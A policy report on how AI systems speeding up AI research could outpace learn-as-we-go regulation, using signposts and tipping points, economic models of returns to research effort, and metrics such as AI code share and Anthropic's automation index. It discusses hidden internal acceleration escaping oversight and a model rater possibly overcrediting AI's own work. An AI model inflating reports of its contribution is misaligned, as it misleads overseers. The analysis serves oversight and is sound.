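# Signposts that AI is speeding up its own development, and when regulators should stop relying on gradual progress

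## What gradual regulation assumes and what a signpost does

The European Union and some American states regulate artificial intelligence the way governments often regulate young technologies. Lawmakers begin with a few duties, collect reports and test results, and revise the rules as they find out what goes wrong. This approach, learn-as-we-go regulation, needs time between revisions and a technology that stays similar during that time. AI companies now use their own systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation of systems. If that speeds up development enough, the lessons of one period may not apply to the next, and a regulator who waits for those lessons will act too late. Planners in other fields have worked on versions of this problem for more than thirty years, and their tools apply fairly well to AI.

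### Rules that arrive in stages

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the largest example. Its first bans on particular practices took effect on 2 February 2025, but its duties on "high-risk" systems have been delayed. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, reported that an amending law of summer 2026, the AI Omnibus, moved the start date for standalone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the date for systems inside products moving from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish the technical standards that companies will follow, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

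The Act also schedules its own review. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 174* gives the legislators' reason, "rapid technological developments", and a date of August 2029 for the first review of the whole law, with another every four years. The European Commission's *Article 112* page adds a yearly assessment of whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission has now issued its first report under that provision. The yearly assessment does not cover how fast capabilities grow.

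California reached a similar position after its governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill. In March 2025, a state working group published a draft report that favoured transparency about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluations and incident reporting, according to Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report*. The state enacted a transparency law, SB 53, that September. The idea is to make companies disclose first and add heavier duties later if the disclosures justify them.

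Both laws assume that capabilities change little enough between revisions of the rules that incidents and evaluations from the last period still inform the next.

How much AI changes within a review period depends heavily on the growth rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In March 2025, Transformer reported that METR put the doubling time at around seven months over the previous six years. METR's later measurements show faster doubling. At seven months per doubling, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in one year and about 116 in four. If the pace doubles, those factors are squared, to about 11 and more than 13,000. Even at the slower rate, the sixteen-month postponement of the EU's standalone high-risk duties leaves room for nearly a fivefold increase.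 METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a hundredfold longer horizon does not mean a hundredfold more danger, so these figures don't measure how outdated the evidence becomes, but they do show how much a fixed calendar depends on a rate that its drafters did not control.

### The case for waiting to learn

There are still good reasons to regulate gradually. The oldest is that regulators know too little about what a technology will do. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) traces this idea to John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that policies should serve as experiments, and to David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people who cannot foresee a technology's side effects should favor decisions they can correct. Rules written early may target the wrong risks and then be hard to remove. The Omnibus gives some support to this worry, since the EU set a date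 for its high-risk duties before the standards for meeting them existed.

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is strong may impose ineffective or unnecessary measures, but governments that wait may leave society exposed. Learn-as-we-go regulation is a reasonable compromise because its early duties impose little burden and mainly produce evidence. The Business Roundtable, an American employers' group, wants a stricter version. It told the White House that rules should address "evidence-based, real-world threats rather than conjectural harm", Transformer reported. California's working group also counted prediction and technical analysis as evidence. A measured change in the pace of AI progress could therefore justify a rule under the working group's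 standard, but not under the Roundtable's, which would allow a rule only after a harm.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make probably the best argument for gradualism in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and they argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If harm comes from use, regulators should watch deployment, which is slow, and can worry less about laboratory research.

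This argument would hold even if laboratory progress were quite fast, but it is weakest inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters, gives two reasons why adoption is easy there. The researchers know the strengths and weaknesses of models they built, and the companies tailor the models to research tasks because those are the tasks their staff know best. Researchers often start using a new model before its public release. An adoption lag that lasts years in a hospital may not exist in the companies developing the next model. Some harms also don't require wide adoption, because a single group with a capable tool for breaking into computers is enough to cause them.

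### Planning around an assumption that may fail

Around the end of the Cold War, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, helped the US Army make plans that reached thirty years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating trends into one likely future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed that planners start instead with something they can know, the assumptions about the future that their existing plan already makes. An assumption is important if its being false would significantly change the plan. James Dewar's later book of the same title calls such assumptions load-bearing. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period would break it, and the dangerous assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

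For each dangerous assumption, the method yields signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* explains them with the example of a dinner on a restaurant patio. The weather forecast is a signpost because it gives early warning of rain, which would ruin the plan. Taking an unreliable car to the garage is a shaping action because it helps the assumption that the car will work hold true. Asking a neighbour on Monday whether you could borrow theirs on Friday is a hedging action because it prepares for that assumption to fail. For an AI regulator, a shaping action would be any measure that keeps progress slow enough for the rules to keep up, and a hedging action might be drafting emergency powers before anyone needs them.

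A signpost is an observable event or measurement showing that a load-bearing assumption is failing or likely to fail. Dewar and colleagues say it should be unambiguous and genuine, and they thought ambiguity was the harder problem. Their example was the assumption that the US Army would keep its primary role in maintaining global stability. Intervention by United Nations troops in one conflict would prove little, and even intervention in three of the next four would leave room for argument. Planners therefore have to decide, preferably beforehand, what combination of confirming and opposing instances will count. To illustrate genuineness, they mention a bank robber with an unloaded gun, a threat that only looks real. Genuineness is also a concern with AI companies, which have commercial reasons to exaggerate how much their systems accelerate research and regulatory reasons to play it down.

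Watching for signposts is sometimes not enough. Dewar and colleagues ask planners who are deciding whether to act at once how soon the assumption could fail, how well anyone can foresee the failure, and how long the response would take to have effect. If the assumption could fail in a year, warning would come six months before, and a response needs eighteen months, then the response has to begin now, even if no signpost has appeared. For a regulator, the response time is the lead time, which is the time needed to detect a change, decide on a response and put it into force.

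### Tipping points, triggers and the Thames

Haasnoot and colleagues developed the idea further in their work on water management in the Rhine delta. They distinguish an adaptation tipping point from a trigger. An adaptation tipping point is the condition under which an action no longer meets the plan's objectives, such as the sea level at which a dike no longer gives the required protection. A trigger, called a threshold in the rest of this report, is the value of a signpost at which planners start a response they chose in advance. A threshold has to come before the tipping point by at least the lead time, or the response will arrive after the plan has failed.

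A tipping point is defined by a condition rather than a date, so people who disagree about the future can still use it. People with different forecasts of sea level rise can agree on the height at which a dike would fail, even if they disagree about the year the sea will reach it. Similarly, a regulator can work out what pace of progress would make an annual review useless without first settling when, or whether, progress will reach that pace.

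London's flood defences show the method in use. According to *Taking an adaptive approach*, the Environment Agency checks indicators such as the rate of sea-level rise and the condition of defences every five years, and updates its plan every ten. Its ten-year monitoring review found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over recent decades and that defences were deteriorating faster. According to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency therefore moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision on how to replace or upgrade the Barrier from 2050 to 2040, because the chosen option must be working by 2070 and needs planning and approval before construction. Planners can also underestimate lead time, as the agency did when it first estimated that planning the downstream upgrades would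 take five years. It now estimates between ten and fifteen.

Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, examined 238 papers and found that the approach was moving from theory into practice, but that climate adaptation often remains too incremental and too slow. This is more evidence of adoption than of success. AI is also a harder case than the Thames, where anyone can read a tide gauge and the reading doesn't affect how the water behaves.

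### AI systems that do AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and engineering. Toner and colleagues define it as any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field, but it is safer to define automation separately from its effect, since a company could hand a great deal of work to AI systems and gain little speed. The work ranges from engineering (writing code, monitoring experiments, fixing bugs) to science (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, deciding how to allocate scarce computing power). An employee of one leading company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself.

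Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems develop better successors, which then do the same. In the strict sense, the loop runs without human help. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, uses the term in close to this sense, for a system good enough at AI development to design a more powerful successor that can then do the same. Others use the term more loosely, and disagreements about whether it has begun are often about what the term means. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), applies it to systems that contribute to their own improvement. The paper finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. As of October 2026, then, there was no public case of the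 strict loop.

More money or chips, among other things, could speed up AI, but data centres take years to build and are hard to hide. Automated research is different because a better model can start working on its successor as soon as it exists. Toner and colleagues also expect a heavily automated research process to leave fewer outputs that people can read, and less time to read them. Automation therefore threatens the assumption behind gradual regulation both by increasing how much changes in each period and by reducing the quality of what regulators learn about it.

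Observers disagree about whether it will. Some see AI research tools as no more remarkable than spreadsheets replacing paper, and the workshop's participants reached no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off. They broadly agreed, however, that explosive scenarios are possible and deserve preparation now. That is enough for Dewar's method, under which an assumption is vulnerable if it could plausibly fail.

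### Three ways the assumption can fail

AI research automation might bring **faster steady progress**, raising the pace once to a new constant rate. This may be happening already. METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, had roughly doubled in pace. Such a change can be hard to see. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, compares the public to a bystander who watches one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another, minutes later, at 300, when both just look very fast. In principle, if progress runs twice as fast, regulators can review the rules twice as often to restore the old amount of change per period. This is limited by how long rules take to change, since a body that needs eighteen months to change a rule cannot usefully revise it every twelve.

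If progress keeps accelerating, each generation of systems shortens the wait for the next, and any fixed review period eventually becomes too long. Suppose, for illustration, that one doubling of capability takes seven months and each later doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before. The first year then contains 1.8 doublings, and the following years 2.2, 2.9, 4.1 and 7.5. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because it would produce infinitely many doublings within six years. Shortages of computing power or slow experiments would presumably intervene first. But a regulator who measured the pace accurately in year three and planned year five around it would expect 2.9 doublings instead of 7.5. The signpost to watch in this case is the change in pace from one period to the next.

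Public systems might keep improving at the usual rate while a company's internal systems improve faster. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which acceleration has few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company, when their impact is suddenly very large. Regulators who learn as they go are poorly placed to notice this, because much of their evidence comes from products already on the market. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law shows. Sarma and colleagues also found no systematic reporting by the leading laboratories on how much of their research AI does.

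Hidden progress can accompany either of the other failures, and it takes away the warning time a regulator would need to respond. Dewar and colleagues faced the same problem with weapons that an enemy might reveal only in battle, as happened with anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. They advised taking some hedging actions immediately.

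## Working out how AI research labour turns into faster progress

Handing most coding to AI systems may speed up a company's progress only slightly, because coding is one part of research, and research is one of several things that improve models. A regulator therefore can't conclude much from a figure such as the share of code that AI writes without an estimate of what it implies for the overall pace. The gain shrinks at each step of that calculation. Better models then speed up the research that produces the next ones, which restores some of the gain, and most of the disagreement is about how much.

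### From faster tasks to faster researchers

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to predict how much time a program saves when one part of it runs faster, and it works for researchers too. Let p be the share of a researcher's working time that goes on tasks AI speeds up, and s the number of times faster those tasks go. Then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 28: 20 hours for the work AI can't help with and 8 for the rest. That is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time, the 20 hours would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to help with more than 90% of the work.

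The result is the researcher uplift, which is how many times as much a researcher gets done in a given time with AI as without it. The value p is a share of the time people used to spend, which can differ a lot from a share of output. A researcher who spent a third of the week writing code and now has AI write all of it gets at most 1.5 times as much done. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) similarly argues that the speed-up in any field of research depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

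### From faster researchers to faster progress

Developers improve models by using more computing power ("compute") and by improving the software, which includes algorithms, data and training methods. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the compute, and it can grow quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a standard measure of error.

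Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Suppose software supplied half of that growth at the baseline rate, the pace before AI contributed much to AI research, and physical compute keeps growing as it did. To double the growth rate of effective compute, software has to supply its original half plus an amount equal to all of the baseline growth, so it has to improve three times as fast. If software supplied two-thirds of baseline growth, it has to improve only 2.5 times as fast.

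Software's share of baseline growth is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four to five times a year. The estimates they collect for efficiency growth range more widely, from 1.5 times a year in training small models to ten times a year for all software improvements together. If efficiency grows three times a year, software would supply about 42% of baseline growth and would have to improve 3.4 times as fast to double overall growth. If efficiency grows ten times a year, software would supply about 60% and would have to improve 2.7 times as fast.

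Software progress depends on compute as well as labour, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Economists often describe such cases with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling the labour alone then multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, and multiplying the rate by 2.5 to 3 takes roughly 6 to 9 times the labour.

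We can also work through the steps forwards, from a change in daily work to the acceleration factor, which is the current pace of progress divided by the baseline rate. The ranges in the last column come from using a software share of one-half to two-thirds.

| Share of work AI speeds up | How much faster it goes | Researcher uplift | Software progress | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
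| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 80% | no limit | 5 | 2.2 | 1.6–1.8 |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1.8–2.1 |
| 95% | no limit | 20 | 4.5 | 2.7–3.3 |

On these assumptions, AI that helps with 80% of the work can't double the pace of progress, however good it gets. Raising that share to 95% matters more than any further improvement at the tasks AI already does.

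Equal weights are a guess, though, and the answer is sensitive to them. If companies spend efficiently, an input's weight should match its share of spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researcher salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is one-third, the same software speed-up would need 16 to 27 times the labour. The Cobb-Douglas form also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a lack of experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's authors, tried to measure how far labour can do this in earlier work, but their findings were inconclusive. AI workers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

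### Why a doubled pace needs rising uplift

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. This prompted Cotra (2026), a METR staff member who had not worked on the assessment, to ask in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what a doubled pace implied about the researchers. She began with the same 2.5 to 3 times for software, then widened the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it were both uncertain. She weighted labour and experiment compute equally, so she squared those figures and got an uplift of 4 to 9 times.

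That is what it takes to reach the faster pace. Sustaining it takes more, because researchers who make discoveries twice as fast also use up the easy ones twice as fast. Before AI helped much, companies offset the growing difficulty by hiring people and buying chips at a fairly steady rate. If they continue at that rate, AI has to make a growing contribution to cover the difference. Cotra therefore put the current uplift, after several months of faster progress, at "maybe" ten, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. This agreement is only limited support for her estimate, which depends on the weight she gave labour. With a weight of one-third, her starting range would have been 8 to 27.

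How quickly the uplift must rise depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose software used to double in efficiency every six months, and each doubling takes twice the research effort of the one before. To keep software improving twice as fast, a company would then need an uplift of 4 at the start and 16 six months later. Cotra's figure of ten implies a slower rise, but the uplift must still increase. A one-off rise to a new constant pace, which looks like the mildest problem gradual regulation could face, is therefore unstable. If the uplift levels off, the pace drifts back towards the baseline rate, and if it grows faster than the difficulty does, progress keeps accelerating. A regulator who learns that the pace of progress has doubled should ask whether the uplift is still rising.

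Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect that the acceleration is compounding, since better models should speed up researchers further. If it is, she wrote, a "naive" extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. The extrapolation holds only if each improvement in AI adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires.

### Returns to research effort

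Economists express that condition as one number, the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains r with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers.

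Now suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the second, four researchers need four and a half months for the third, and progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If that pattern continued without limit, progress would become infinite after eight months, so the toy model must break down before then. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last (r above 1) and slows down when it takes more (r below 1). When it takes exactly twice as many, r equals 1 and the pace stays constant.

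Even if r is below 1, software can improve too quickly for regulators to keep up. In an example from Forethought, software doubles in the first month after full automation. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. With an r of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Gradual regulation might eventually recover in the first case, but only after a year in which the rules fell far behind.

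The r in this argument describes a situation that has never existed, in which AI labour grows, compute doesn't, and people do none of the research. Researchers have to estimate r from decades in which human staff, chips and software all grew together. Forethought reports several estimates by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends. The median for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates elsewhere were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought adjusted upwards for gains these studies miss, such as new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run, and arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for the fixed supply of compute.

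Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Whitfill in a later paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They report central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But the 90% intervals for the three subfields begin at 0.7, 0.4 and 1.1, so the data for two of them are compatible with progress that fades.

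Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that Ho and Whitfill use the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for research labour, and that number depends on where they draw the boundary of a field. Leaving out work done after the main training run probably makes r look too low. The growth of compute over the same period probably makes it look too high, because some of the progress that the studies credit to researchers may have come from the extra compute. This last problem seems to me the most serious, because the argument assumes a fixed supply of chips.

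### Experiments, training time and harder ideas

Forethought offers several replies to the worry that limited compute for experiments will slow progress. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Plentiful AI labour could find bugs before a run starts, choose experiments better and stop them once the result is clear. Research could also move towards methods that need little compute, such as improving the prompts and tools used with an existing model.

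The first reply fails if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. A company that uses the freed compute to train more ambitious models would then need more ambitious experiments too, and its chips could run only about as many experiments as before. Whitfill and Wu's data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion in that case, but that it still could if small experiments remain good guides to large models. Nobody has settled which is true, and companies could probably learn a lot about it from their own records.

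Some algorithms also bring large gains only when training compute is high. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings fairly small gains when compute is low. Cunningham and colleagues show that in an extreme version of this, better algorithms would raise capabilities only up to a limit set by the available compute, and further progress would require more chips.

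Training time is a separate limit, since a run can take three months or more and the new model can't help with research until the run ends. Forethought replies that developers can improve a model without retraining it, and can use some of any efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could make its runs three times shorter and its models effectively ten times larger. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives this limit more weight. He finds that growth can run away towards infinity only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop quickly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never runs away like this. Such growth would still be fast enough to outpace reviews held on a fixed schedule.

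The value of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find on average, but AI may help much more with some ideas than with others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. As that one becomes more efficient, the other accounts for a growing share of the compute used, and progress stalls for the same reason that Amdahl's law has a ceiling. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. A regulator could easily mistake the start of a spurt for the start of a longer acceleration.

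Salvaggio (2026) raises a related objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He argues that recent gains come largely from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, and don't show that models can choose a research question or recognise a failed approach. If he is right, the share of work that AI can speed up may be well below 100%. Forethought responds to the general worry about ceilings by arguing that human researchers are unlikely to be close to the best possible, so AI should have plenty of room to surpass them. This addresses concerns about the final limit better than concerns about uneven progress on the way there.

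METR looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic that would prevent further progress and saw no evidence of significant ones, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is the most direct evidence on the question so far. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out. Outsiders therefore can't tell how hard METR looked or what it would have counted as a significant bottleneck.

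### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Forethought's condition applies after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a METR researcher, derived a condition that also applies while people still do part of the research. It tests for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI would keep speeding up its own progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their September 2026 paper, they judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough for this but appeared to be strengthening.

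Their test multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The authors take both to be tripling each year, which gives a value of 1.
- The response of capabilities to efficiency comes from Epoch's capability index, the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 2.7-fold increase in effective compute has gone with a rise of about 6.5 points.
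- The response of research to capabilities is the extra research effort a company gets from each additional ECI point. The authors had almost no direct evidence for it.

So they calculated that each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for instance, so switching to it would have to make the company's research 15% more productive. They then compared this with a rough estimate based on a fourfold uplift later reported by Anthropic's staff, which they think is very likely an overestimate. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, and the true figure would be lower still if fourfold is an overestimate.

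A feedback loop that falls short of this test can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.6, so each gain in efficiency leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large, which leads to a third, and so on. Together they come to about 2.5 times the first gain. If outside inputs keep growing, feedback of that strength could eventually more than double the pace of software progress without becoming self-sustaining. The September conclusion is therefore compatible with METR's finding in November. The test is also much stricter than a regulator needs, because a review schedule can fail long before acceleration becomes self-sustaining.

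The conclusion depends on inputs that could change soon. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Of their figures, the growth of algorithmic efficiency matters most. They use a 2024 study's estimate of three times a year, but also list a 2026 estimate of ten times a year. With the higher figure and everything else unchanged, the required gain falls from 15% per point to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. But research inputs, especially the compute that runs AI workers, may also have grown faster, which would raise the requirement again.

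The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the gain from the newest models may be larger. If uplift has risen from four to the twelve that staff now report, the loop would pass the 15% test as long as the models behind the rise are no more than about seven ECI points better. If labour makes up only half of research effort, that limit falls to between three and four points. If staff overstate their uplift, the result would be lower still.

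Evidence that algorithms depend on scale would count against acceleration. The 6.5 points come from studies of what happens when companies add compute, and the paper assumes that better software has the same effect. If software alone delivered only four points, the required gain would rise to 25% per point. The largest gap in the data is how much companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. The paper found almost no public figures for this spending, which are needed to estimate both how fast research inputs are growing and how much AI adds to them.

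## Measuring how much research work AI does

Companies publish much more about how much of their code AI writes than about what they spend on running AI as a researcher. Other measures of AI research automation are AI's share of experiments, decisions, working time or spending. These measures appeal to regulators because they are easy to explain and many use records that companies already keep. But most of these shares can rise while the pace of progress stays the same.

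### AI-written code

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a later figure of 50% from Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google has since reported 75%. These figures are the share of all new code at Google that AI generated and engineers accepted. The total includes code for Search, Maps and advertising, so the figures cover much more than AI research.

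Anthropic's series starts lower and rises faster. Its report *When AI builds itself* says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share is the number of lines Anthropic can attribute to Claude divided by all lines merged into production. The Decoder's headline about the same report gave a figure of over 90%, which comes from public estimates by Anthropic's leaders that also count scripts and experimental code. Combining the two figures in one series would show a ten-point jump that never happened. The lower figure is also conservative, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that no person wrote by hand. The broader count may be more relevant to a regulator interested in research, since a lot of research code never reaches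 production.

AI's share of code can rise without people writing less. Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024, so the 20% not credited to Claude could be as much as 1.6 times all the code they merged per day then.

The share also counts every line equally. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. In another case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to trace the fault to a single debugging setting, which would usually take two or three days. Finding that fault probably mattered more to research than the 800 fixes did, but it would add very little to a count of lines.

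As the share of code written by AI approaches 100%, it stops being informative, and the speed of development depends on the tasks people still do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. A company where AI writes 95% of the code could have a backlog of reviews, then automate them and speed up considerably over the next year, while the share stays at 95%. So although a low share is good evidence that automation hasn't gone far, a high one is little help in predicting what happens next.

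### Anthropic's automation index

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a measure that covers the whole research process. O\*NET is a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its tasks for computer researchers are too vague to track automation. Epoch's researchers wrote their own list of more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. They then rated how much current AI automates each one:

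- **0:** AI adds nothing.
- **1 (marginal):** AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up.
- **2 (assists):** AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything.
- **3 (collaborates):** AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.
- **4 (leads):** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.
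- **5 (autonomous):** AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic applied this scale to its own work and published the results in September 2026 as the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, but in early November the August figures were still the latest made public.

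The index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how fast it gets done, although Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. "Leads" is also weaker than it sounds, because a person still makes the request and approves the result. Claude could lead every task in a project whose goals were chosen by people alone.

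In METR's November assessment, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports, Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The index's figure of 26% is compatible with that conclusion if the work Claude leads consists mostly of well-defined, less important tasks.

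Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. The models used internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Epoch calls the scale "quite subjective" even when people do the rating. A model may give AI too much credit, and the records may add to this bias because agents log nearly everything they do, while people settle many things in conversation. If that bias stayed constant, it would distort the level of the index more than the trend. A change of rater is more worrying for a regulator, because a more lenient model could raise the index even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could address this by having one model rate the February and August records together, and by having outsiders rate a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

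Anthropic has already tested a model judge in a different study. It took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It chose the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge chose the models' ideas only about 20% of the time, so it was not simply favouring the models. A similar check on the index would mix in records of work that people are known to have led, and count how often the rater credits that work to Claude.

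Even with perfect ratings, the share of work above a cut-off moves unevenly. Suppose the degree of automation varies across tasks along a bell curve, and every task advances at the same steady rate. If the share at level 4 goes from 1% to 26% in six months, it reaches about 85% after another six months and more than 99% six months later. The index would seem to accelerate and then stall, although the pace of automation never changed. A regulator therefore shouldn't expect the index to keep rising 25 points every six months, or be reassured if it slows near the top.

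The absence of level-5 work is not very reassuring either. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation in an earlier risk report. Chan and colleagues add that automating the last human bottleneck, such as setting research direction, could speed up progress dramatically but appear as only a small change in the metrics.

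### The GovAI metrics

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the AI governance research group GovAI, propose fourteen metrics and recommend using them together. Six of the metrics track how companies organise research and divide it between people and AI.

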